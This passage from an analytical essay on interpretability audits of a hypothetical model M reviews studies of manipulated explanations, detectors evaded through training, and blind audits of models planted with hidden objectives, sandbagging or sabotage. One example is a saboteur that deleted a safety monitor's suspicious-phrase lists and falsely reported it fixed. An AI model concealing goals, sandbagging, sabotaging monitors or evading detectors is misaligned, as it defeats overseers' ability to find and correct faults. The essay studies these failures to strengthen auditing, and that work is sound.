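M's auditors could train several SAEs and pool the features, but the benefit grows slowly as SAEs are added. Across nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. Changing how the SAEs are trained helps more. Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity agreed more often than those that keep only the $k$ largest activities. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older design, found that more than 90% of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

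Attribution graphs often fail to give a readable account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which includes the Dallas example, reports that the graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is the researchers' own judgement, and a satisfying account may still be wrong. Unreadable graphs also create a selection problem. If M's auditors set aside the transcripts whose graphs they cannot read, they may be left with the simplest ones and miss a deceptive plan, which is unlikely to be simple.

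### Comparisons with plain probes

If an SAE isolates the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of its features should do well on unfamiliar inputs, because it has fewer irrelevant details to fit. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with detectors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals), then tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

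Even on the unfamiliar prompts, a plain linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Detectors using a single SAE feature did much worse. Those using about 20 features fitted the training prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed a plain probe, because "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture of many concepts that a short list of features can't capture well. Another of their experiments doesn't depend on whether that is true. They trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which uses every feature. Its ranking score was only 0.002 lower than with the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded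 information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar inputs. This undercuts any inference that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive, since a plain probe could read the information from the original activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE-based probes with plain ones on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, they selected the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option made results slightly worse on average. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected SAEs to help in these conditions. On eight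 tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as text translated into another language, SAE probes often generalised worse than plain ones.

Kantamneni and co-authors report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a stronger baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result a little more credible.

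Both teams found SAEs useful for spotting faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature responding to question marks was one of the best at separating harmless from harmful prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Without the SAE, they might have missed this and trained a probe that partly detected punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can find such faults too.

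These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs as a tool for auditing M, because M's auditors have no confirmed examples of a hidden goal to train a plain probe on. If they use examples from another model or write their own, they have to show that the probe still works on M. SAEs avoid this problem, but the experiments give little reason to believe that M has no hidden goal just because an SAE doesn't reveal one.

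### Labels that are wrong

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features using their published labels, along with rival methods. For each of 500 concepts per setting, a language model wrote passages that contained the concept, and some that used a related word in a different sense. The benchmark scored each method on detecting the concept and on steering Gemma 2 models towards it. In the table, the detection score is the chance of ranking a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is higher for fluent, relevant answers that include the concept.

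| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

The gap between the two SAE rows is the most informative part, because it shows that the dictionaries usually contained a feature that tracked the concept well, but it often wasn't the one whose label named the concept. Automated labelling caused much of the detection failure, as Wu and colleagues suspected. They say the labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract patterns. For M, this would directly rebut the labels subclaim, because the auditors could be watching the wrong feature when the same dictionary contained a better one.

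Choosing better detectors did not improve steering, so a feature can track a concept without giving much control over it. The success of word counting suggests that the artificial passages were easy to recognise from their vocabulary. Integrated gradients was not designed to detect concepts, so its poor score is weak evidence of how well it explains predictions.

SAEs have since done better. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the automated labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. On several of the sites, steering with the relabelled features came close to LoRA, a common and lightweight form of fine-tuning, though it remained below prompting. The results barely changed when Jørgensen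 and Hansen removed the step that had screened features for their effect on outputs, so labels chosen only by correlation mostly did describe what the features cause.

This intervention experiment is probably the best recent evidence for SAE labels. But the method kept only the 50 best matches per site from dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and it tuned the steering strength separately for each match. The result shows that some features have labels that pass a causal test. Testing whether a "deception" feature is among them would require a separate experiment, with plenty of text that people had reliably tagged as deceptive.

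Activation verbalizers, which describe a single set of activations in words, raise a similar problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing verbalizers can give incomplete or invented descriptions. In the alternative it proposes, one model reconstructs the source text from the activations, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction. A reader can inspect the reconstruction to see where a false detail came from. Across six kinds of text, this method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best existing method, and details up to 9.3 points more often.

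Recovering the source text is a sensible test because the answer can be checked, but M's auditors already have the text. They want to know what M computed and did not write down, which usually can't be checked against a right answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether descriptions represent the target model's knowledge at all, and the benchmark results that Barez and colleagues cite show that this doubt is realistic. A useful control would be to swap in activations from a different prompt and see whether the description changes to match.

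### Cues that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when the user of an explanation does not know what to look for, as the researchers did in most of these experiments. The team trained image models to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A model counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

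When the X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from the faulty models did highlight it. On a scale where 1 means identical pictures, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a normal model was faulty. The maps were again insensitive to the model, which undermines findings that a model is faulty as well as findings that it is sound.

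If the X-rays had no tag, the maps could not highlight one. For three of the four attribution methods, the faulty and normal models' maps of these images were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault did affect the maps. But someone with only the faulty model would have no normal map for comparison, and no reason to connect an odd-looking map with hospital tags. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but its scores for other concepts did not clearly reveal a cue that nobody had tested for. It also had trouble detecting a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur.

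Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a false cue, and the researchers told only half of the groups what kinds of cue to look for. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifiers:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
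| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers. For M, this result weakens the inference that there was nothing suspicious to find because the auditors saw nothing suspicious.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and it offers a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of faulty models with explanations of sound ones. M's auditors don't have a version of M that they know is sound. They could compare M with a copy saved earlier in training, but that would reveal a hidden goal only if M acquired it after that point.

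## Experiments testing whether explanations can be manipulated

The failures described so far were unintended, but researchers have also deliberately built models and inputs that produce misleading explanations. If someone did this to M, the audit could report no problems regardless of M's goals, which would undermine the audit record.

### Same behaviour, different explanation

Training and testing show how a model responds to the kinds of input it normally receives. They leave its response to other inputs largely open, and many explanation methods depend on that response. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. The gradient explanation of this simple model is just its weights, so the discrimination is easy to see. Now suppose the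 bank also records tax, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax} = 0$, so adding a multiple of this quantity to the score changes no decision:

| Model | Weight on gender | Weight on income | Weight on tax | Score for a man with income 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | 1.0 |

Gender now looks trivial compared with income and tax, although the two models discriminate equally. Their outputs differ only for tax rates that nobody pays.

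Anders and colleagues proved a general version for cases where real data vary in only $d$ of the $D$ directions in which inputs could vary. For any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient explanation close to the target. After scaling, the mean squared error between that explanation and the target is at most $d/D$. If images had 150,000 input values but varied in only 1,500 independent ways, the error would be at most 0.01.

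They also propose a remedy: keep only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. In the bank example, both models then get weights of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03, and gender's is again the largest. The remedy would be harder to apply to M, because someone would have to establish which directions those are. It also discards information about unusual inputs, on which a hidden goal may become active.

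Methods that query the model on artificial inputs have a similar weakness. LIME, for example, explains a decision by altering the input many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that classified real cases by race or gender alone but used neither on the artificial inputs. The table shows how often the explanation no longer gave race or gender as the main reason.

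| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original biased ones in every test case. Those built to fool SHAP made different decisions in 9 to 25% of cases, so the SHAP results are weaker evidence that an explanation can change while behaviour stays the same.

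Someone who can't change a model may still be able to manipulate its explanations by changing the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice. The network classified the photographs as before, but its heat maps matched whatever target the researchers had chosen. One map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". All six attribution methods tested were vulnerable, including integrated gradients.

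The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ shows how this can happen. At $(1.001, 1)$ the output is 1.001 and the gradient gives all the credit to $x_1$. At $(1, 1.001)$ the output is the same, but all the credit goes to $x_2$. Many networks consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks like this one, and the gradient jumps at each kink even though the output does not. For a smooth network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

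$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs with the same output. $d$ is the distance between them along the surface of inputs that share this output, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of that surface nearby. A kink has unlimited curvature, so the bound does not limit manipulation there. Smoothing the kinks while computing the explanation recovered the original heat maps and made the maps harder, though not impossible, to manipulate.

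Pictures of what individual neurons respond to can also be manipulated. Researchers make these "feature visualizations" by adjusting an image until it strongly activates a neuron. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) changed the visualizations for the whole last layer of an image network to arbitrary pictures, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They call this a proof of concept and say the scenario may rarely be plausible. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that made a "wolf spider" neuron's visualization look more like a Dalmatian and preserved accuracy better than a rival method.

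### Small changes to text

Explanations of language models can also be manipulated. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) made gradient explanations of text models highlight words such as "the" without changing the models' predictions.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE readings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They tried to find the single-token changes to short texts that would most alter the list of most active features. After such a change, only about 20 to 30% of the original features remained on the list. They also tried to switch off particular features and succeeded about 90% of the time.

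The models' activations seemed to change much less. Plain probes for broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful, missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings are fragile even when the model's understanding is stable, but they say they are not rejecting SAEs. Each probe tested only one property, so other information in the activations may have changed. One new word in a text of ten or twenty words can also change the text's meaning, and a good explanation should then change too.

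Their test with ordinary synonyms is more relevant to an audit that nobody is attacking. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66 to 73% of the most active features in place and never switched any of the selected features on or off. This suggests that M's auditors should trust a reading of one well-chosen feature more than a summary of everything active.

Even single features can depend on wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested SAE features on paraphrases. In one example, changing "favorite color" to "most cherished color" moved a feature from 128th to 205th when features were ranked by activity. An SAE that keeps only the 128 most active features would count that feature as active in the first sentence and inactive in the second.

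The results of concept methods can also change with the examples that define the concept. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) reports that altering the example images substantially changed TCAV scores, and that random noise could do the same.

### A developer that wants approval

A developer has an obvious motive to present favourable explanations. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use "fairwashing" to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. In *Fairwashing*, they showed that someone could justify an unfair model's decisions with a simple set of rules that closely matched them but looked much fairer. According to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), such explanations can also fit new groups of people and other models.

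A developer may not need to tamper with anything to influence an explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) identify four choices that shape an explanation: the method, its settings, the details of the model and the reference data. On one credit dataset, they found more than 100 different changes for each applicant that would have reversed the decision. On another dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even in those cases. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a provider can often pick an explanation that leaves out a sensitive attribute.

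M's developer would have similar freedom to choose a baseline, a dictionary and the threshold at which a feature counts as having driven an action. It could train several SAEs and report the one whose "deception" features activate least. Auditing only features that recur across training runs would reduce this freedom. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that recurring features also have more accurate labels, but that less stable features can still help reconstruct the activations, so ignoring them could reduce the audit's coverage.

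Researchers have shown that explanations can be manipulated, mostly in experiments on small classifiers that make decisions about individuals. It is conjecture that a frontier developer would do this in a safety case. Selective reporting seems the more plausible risk, since it takes little effort and people can do it without thinking of themselves as dishonest.

### An outsider who alters the data

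Frontier developers train on large amounts of text written by strangers, some of whom might want to influence the model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes attacks in which altered training data distort later explanations, sometimes only for chosen inputs. The most worrying attacks for M use a hidden trigger that changes the model's output but leaves the explanation looking normal. An auditor could then read a transcript containing the harmful behaviour and still find nothing wrong with M's reasons for it.

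These too are demonstrations, but on much smaller models and mostly with older attribution methods. It remains a conjecture that an outsider could do the same to an SAE audit of a frontier model. The outsider would have to influence both M's behaviour and how M represents that behaviour internally, probably without knowing which tools the auditors would use. Altering the texts that M reads after release is easier, and the experiments by Li and colleagues more closely resemble that threat.

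### Training against an explanation

The third kind of distortion can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer rewards a model for producing good readings on an internal detector, the model may behave better, or it may only change what the detector measures. According to *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, critics of this practice expect that optimizing against an interpretability technique will eventually degrade it.

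Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with an internal lie detector can produce either honest models or deceptive ones whose lies the detector misses. Honesty was more likely when the detector was more accurate, when the model explored less during training, and when training kept it closer to an honest starting model.

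*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that one training method kept toxic content detectable by probes and another did not. The researchers could not tell whether the first method had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* gives a more encouraging result. The company used probes to reward a Gemma 3 model for correcting or withdrawing false statements, and the probes worked equally well on the model after training. The training, together with a system that checks and corrects answers as the model writes them, reduced false statements by 58%. Only about 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false statements in the first place, so the experiment may not show what stronger training pressure would do.

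Goodfire attributes part of its success to running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training could not improve its score by changing its own activations. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model's activations, and some of their models still learned to evade it by changing what they wrote. A frozen copy therefore prevents one kind of evasion but not all. Goodfire calls its result "only a first data point".

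Training has defeated a detector in some demonstrations but not in others. It is a conjecture that training M against one explanation method would also make the others unreliable. A milder form of the problem could arise even if explanation methods were never used to compute a reward. Suppose M's auditors find a suspicious feature, the developer retrains M, and they repeat this until an audit finds nothing suspicious. This process selects for versions of M that pass the audit, which may include versions with a problem the audit can't detect.

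### How much these defences help

Most of these demonstrations required deliberate design. A network is unlikely to learn by accident to recognise LIME's artificial inputs and behave well on them, which is a good reason not to assume manipulation in every audit. This reasoning does not apply to models trained against a detector, because the training process itself pushes them towards evading it.

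Keeping an explanation method out of training removes the direct pressure to fool it, so the method can serve as a held-out test. The developer also has to keep the method out of decisions about which version to release, or at least count how often it used the method in those decisions.

Using several explanation methods also makes manipulation harder. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and Baniecki and Biecek report that an average of several explanations is harder to manipulate than a single explanation. The gain is smaller if the methods share a weakness, so a second gradient method would add less protection than an experiment that changes M's activations.

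Giving outsiders access to the weights is probably the best defence against a developer that wants approval. Slack and colleagues assumed that the auditor could only query the model. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing remains possible as long as auditors rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. With the weights, outsiders can also train their own SAEs and choose methods that the developer did not know about when it trained M. Bordt and colleagues caution that code review may expose an explicit attack but can't easily show that a developer chose one reasonable-looking model over another because of its explanations.

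### What the safety case would have to document

Even a modest chance of manipulation can matter. Take the audit from the earlier example that misses only 5% of hidden goals, with a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose that, if M has a hidden goal, there is a 10% chance that training has also made the audit blind to it. The chance of a clean result despite a hidden goal rises to

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5\%$$

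The likelihood ratio falls to about 6.6, and the reviewer's remaining doubt after a clean audit rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. To justify a figure well below 10%, M's developer would need to record:

- every use of an explanation method, probe or SAE in training M, filtering its data or choosing between versions, and which methods it kept out of all three;
- how many versions of M it audited, what the auditors found in each, and what it changed afterwards;
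- who chose the methods, baselines, features and thresholds, whether they did so before seeing any results, and what the rejected choices would have shown;
- where M's training data, the SAE's training texts and any concept examples came from, and how it checked them for tampering;
- how often the audit's findings changed when the auditors paraphrased the transcripts or retrained the SAE;
- what outsiders with access to the weights found using methods of their own choice.

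Outsiders with the weights and transcripts could repeat the paraphrase tests. But they would need access to the developer's training logs to learn how many versions it discarded or what it rewarded during training, because they could not work that out from the weights.

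## Blind audits of models with planted faults

The miss rates used so far for M's audit were invented. To measure real ones, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it. These blind audits come closest to measuring a detection rate, so they are more directly relevant than other experiments to how much weight M's audit deserves.

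A good blind audit also has two controls that few studies combine. It includes models with no planted faults, because auditors could otherwise get a perfect score by calling every model faulty. It also compares auditors who have explanation tools with auditors who don't, because a team that can both chat with the model and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may succeed because of the chat.

The auditor's instructions can also affect the result. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the prompt allows an AI auditor to answer that a model has no hidden behaviour. But it also tells the auditor to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which could encourage false alarms.

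### One hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training) would rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

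*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAE features helped the teams identify the objective. But the three of the four teams that succeeded had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, the agent saw signs in the interpretability results that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that both interpretability and the data search were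 key to finding the objective. Anthropic had developed the agents on this model, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into descriptions, provide a cleaner test of what explanations add. Auditors who had them but not the training data found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts this at four to five times the baseline rate, which implies a baseline of about 3%. The descriptions helped, but auditors still missed the motivation in at least 85% of attempts.

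All these figures concern one planted objective. More runs would show more precisely how often the agents find it, but would reveal little about how often they would find a different one.

### A game the auditors lost

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder test, in which a red team tried to fool auditors looking for sandbagging (hiding one's abilities during a test). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the five models the red team prepared. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

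The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
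| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the auditors were right only about Oak. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was just a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, and the auditors had an identical unpadded copy as their trusted reference. They expected Yew to be more capable than it was, so they read its ordinary mistakes as sandbagging. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the auditors probably exaggerated their percentages.)

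Most of these errors came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The auditors had also trained probes to distinguish the model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. The probes gave strong, consistent signs of deception in Cedar, but the auditors did not rely on them because they could not establish that the probes were detecting deception. Double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. In this game the explanations contained better evidence than the behavioural tests, but the auditors had no good way to know that at the time.

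The auditors changed their minds about Cedar when fine-tuning it on a single correct answer sharply raised its scores, as one would expect if it had been hiding its ability. The same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking tests by 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. The method also gave a false alarm by raising Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points.

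Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only after they knew which models were sandbagging. Both sandbagging models had prominent features related to errors, hedging or refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But when the researchers ran the same tests on the original Llama 3.3 model, its most active feature concerned refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing, so an auditor could easily have flagged it too. The researchers remain divided about whether SAEs would have helped.

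In their first verdicts, the auditors cleared one of the two sandbagging models and none of the three benign ones. The likelihood ratio for a clean verdict, which is the share of benign models cleared divided by the share of sandbagging models cleared, was therefore zero. Taken at face value, a clean verdict was evidence of sandbagging. In the second phase, the auditors cleared one of the two sandbaggers and one of the three benign models, for a ratio of $(1/3)/(1/2) \approx 0.67$, so a clean verdict should still have slightly increased suspicion. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate. In a trial game where the red team made only a token effort, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

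### Fifty-six faulty models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test models. It had 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that only appears to pass its tests. They then trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

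With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a behavioural tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue helped most, raising success to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

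The value of tools that read or change activations depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. They lowered average success by 3.8 percentage points on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

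SAEs did help in one case. The agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But two behavioural tools each led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. On another model, the SAE correctly showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and never discovered that the model was cheating on tests. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues, so SAEs may be more useful than these results suggest.

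Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent's task is to name it, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms in a way that would help M's developer. An agent with ten guesses would presumably also name ten faults in a model with no planted fault.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic's most successful blind audit used no explanations. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. An automated agent put each model through about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results.

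He classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, though he noted some warning signs in the benign models. The evidence against the saboteurs was blatant. When a user asked one saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it deleted the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the service was fixed.

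The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they did not show up in its averages and summaries, and the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The saboteurs also had no training in concealing what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues say that models whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

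In another exercise, Anthropic used realistic variants of its training process to make four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Its automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their ordinary counterparts, and a brief manual review found serious deception in each. But the review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four counterparts. An auditor with only one model to examine might have struggled to tell which group it came from.

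### From detection rates to likelihood ratios

Catching three saboteurs out of three sounds like a detection rate of 100%, but it is also what a much worse audit could achieve by luck. If an audit catches each fault with probability $d$, it catches $n$ out of $n$ with probability $d^n$. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $d$ that would make a perfect score a one-in-twenty event:

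$$d_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

The audit might therefore miss up to 63% of such faults. Suppose that clean models always pass. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then the chance that a clean model passes (1) divided by the chance that a faulty one does:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.37} \approx 1.6$$

A clean result from such an audit would lower a reviewer's doubt about M only from 10% to 6.6%. The next table shows how the assured ratio grows with the number of planted faults.

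| Planted faults caught | Lower bound on detection rate | Assured likelihood ratio | Doubt left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 3.9 | 2.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 7.2 | 1.5% |
| 56 of 56 | 95% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% | 34 | 0.3% |

For perfect scores, the assured ratio is roughly a third of the number of faults caught. The 7 of 10 is a real result from an Anthropic agent that looks for planted behaviours through conversation. Its assured ratio is about the same as that of the perfect score on three saboteurs, because ten trials provide more evidence than three. One of the agent's three misses was a form of research sandbagging that looks like ordinary inability.

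Auditors would have to catch 56 different faults in a row to justify the likelihood ratio of 19 that earlier examples used for the good audit. AuditBench contains 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours, so they are not 56 independent tests. Its best tool succeeded in 58% of runs, which would give a ratio of 2.4 if clean models always passed. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would give a ratio of 1.3 under the same assumption.

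A lower bound on the detection rate is a pessimistic summary, but it seems the better figure for a safety case because the developer bears the burden of proof. An alternative is to start by assuming that every detection rate is equally likely, which gives an expected miss rate of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ catches in $n$ attempts. For three saboteurs that is 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5 and reduces the doubt from 10% to 2.2%. This is a reasonable personal estimate, but it relies heavily on the starting assumption.

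The table also assumes no false alarms, which may make clean results look stronger than they are. Treutlein and colleagues tested only two benign models. Both passed, but this could easily happen even if only half of all benign models would pass. In that case the assured ratio for a clean result falls to $0.5/0.63 \approx 0.8$, and a clean result would no longer be assured to count in the model's favour. A developer that wants credit for clean audits therefore has to test many benign models as well as many faulty ones.

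An alarm can carry much more weight than a clean result from the same audit. Suppose that an audit catches 37% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of clean models:

$$\text{alarm: } \frac{0.37}{0.05} = 7.4, \qquad \text{clean result: } \frac{0.95}{0.63} \approx 1.5$$

An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 45%, while a clean result lowers it only to 6.9%. The auditors can also confirm an alarm by other means, as the agent did when it questioned the model about bottled water, but they can judge a clean result only by the audit's error rates.

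M's developer can't apply even the saboteur audit's modest ratio of 1.6 to M, because that audit relied on transcripts and M's audit relies on an SAE and attribution. The developer would need results from blind audits that used the same tools as M's audit on many faulty and clean models, and none of these studies provides them.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

These calculations also assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily others can find it. They chose three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in small language models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally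 often. They also made "distilled" versions by training fresh models on the outputs of the quirky ones.

An investigator then tried to identify each quirk with an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models and 16.3% on the distilled ones. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault would arise, the average success rate was 10.8%. They suggest that the unnatural style of the data used to plant quirks may leave signs that make the directly trained models easier to interpret, and that distilled models do not inherit these signs. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

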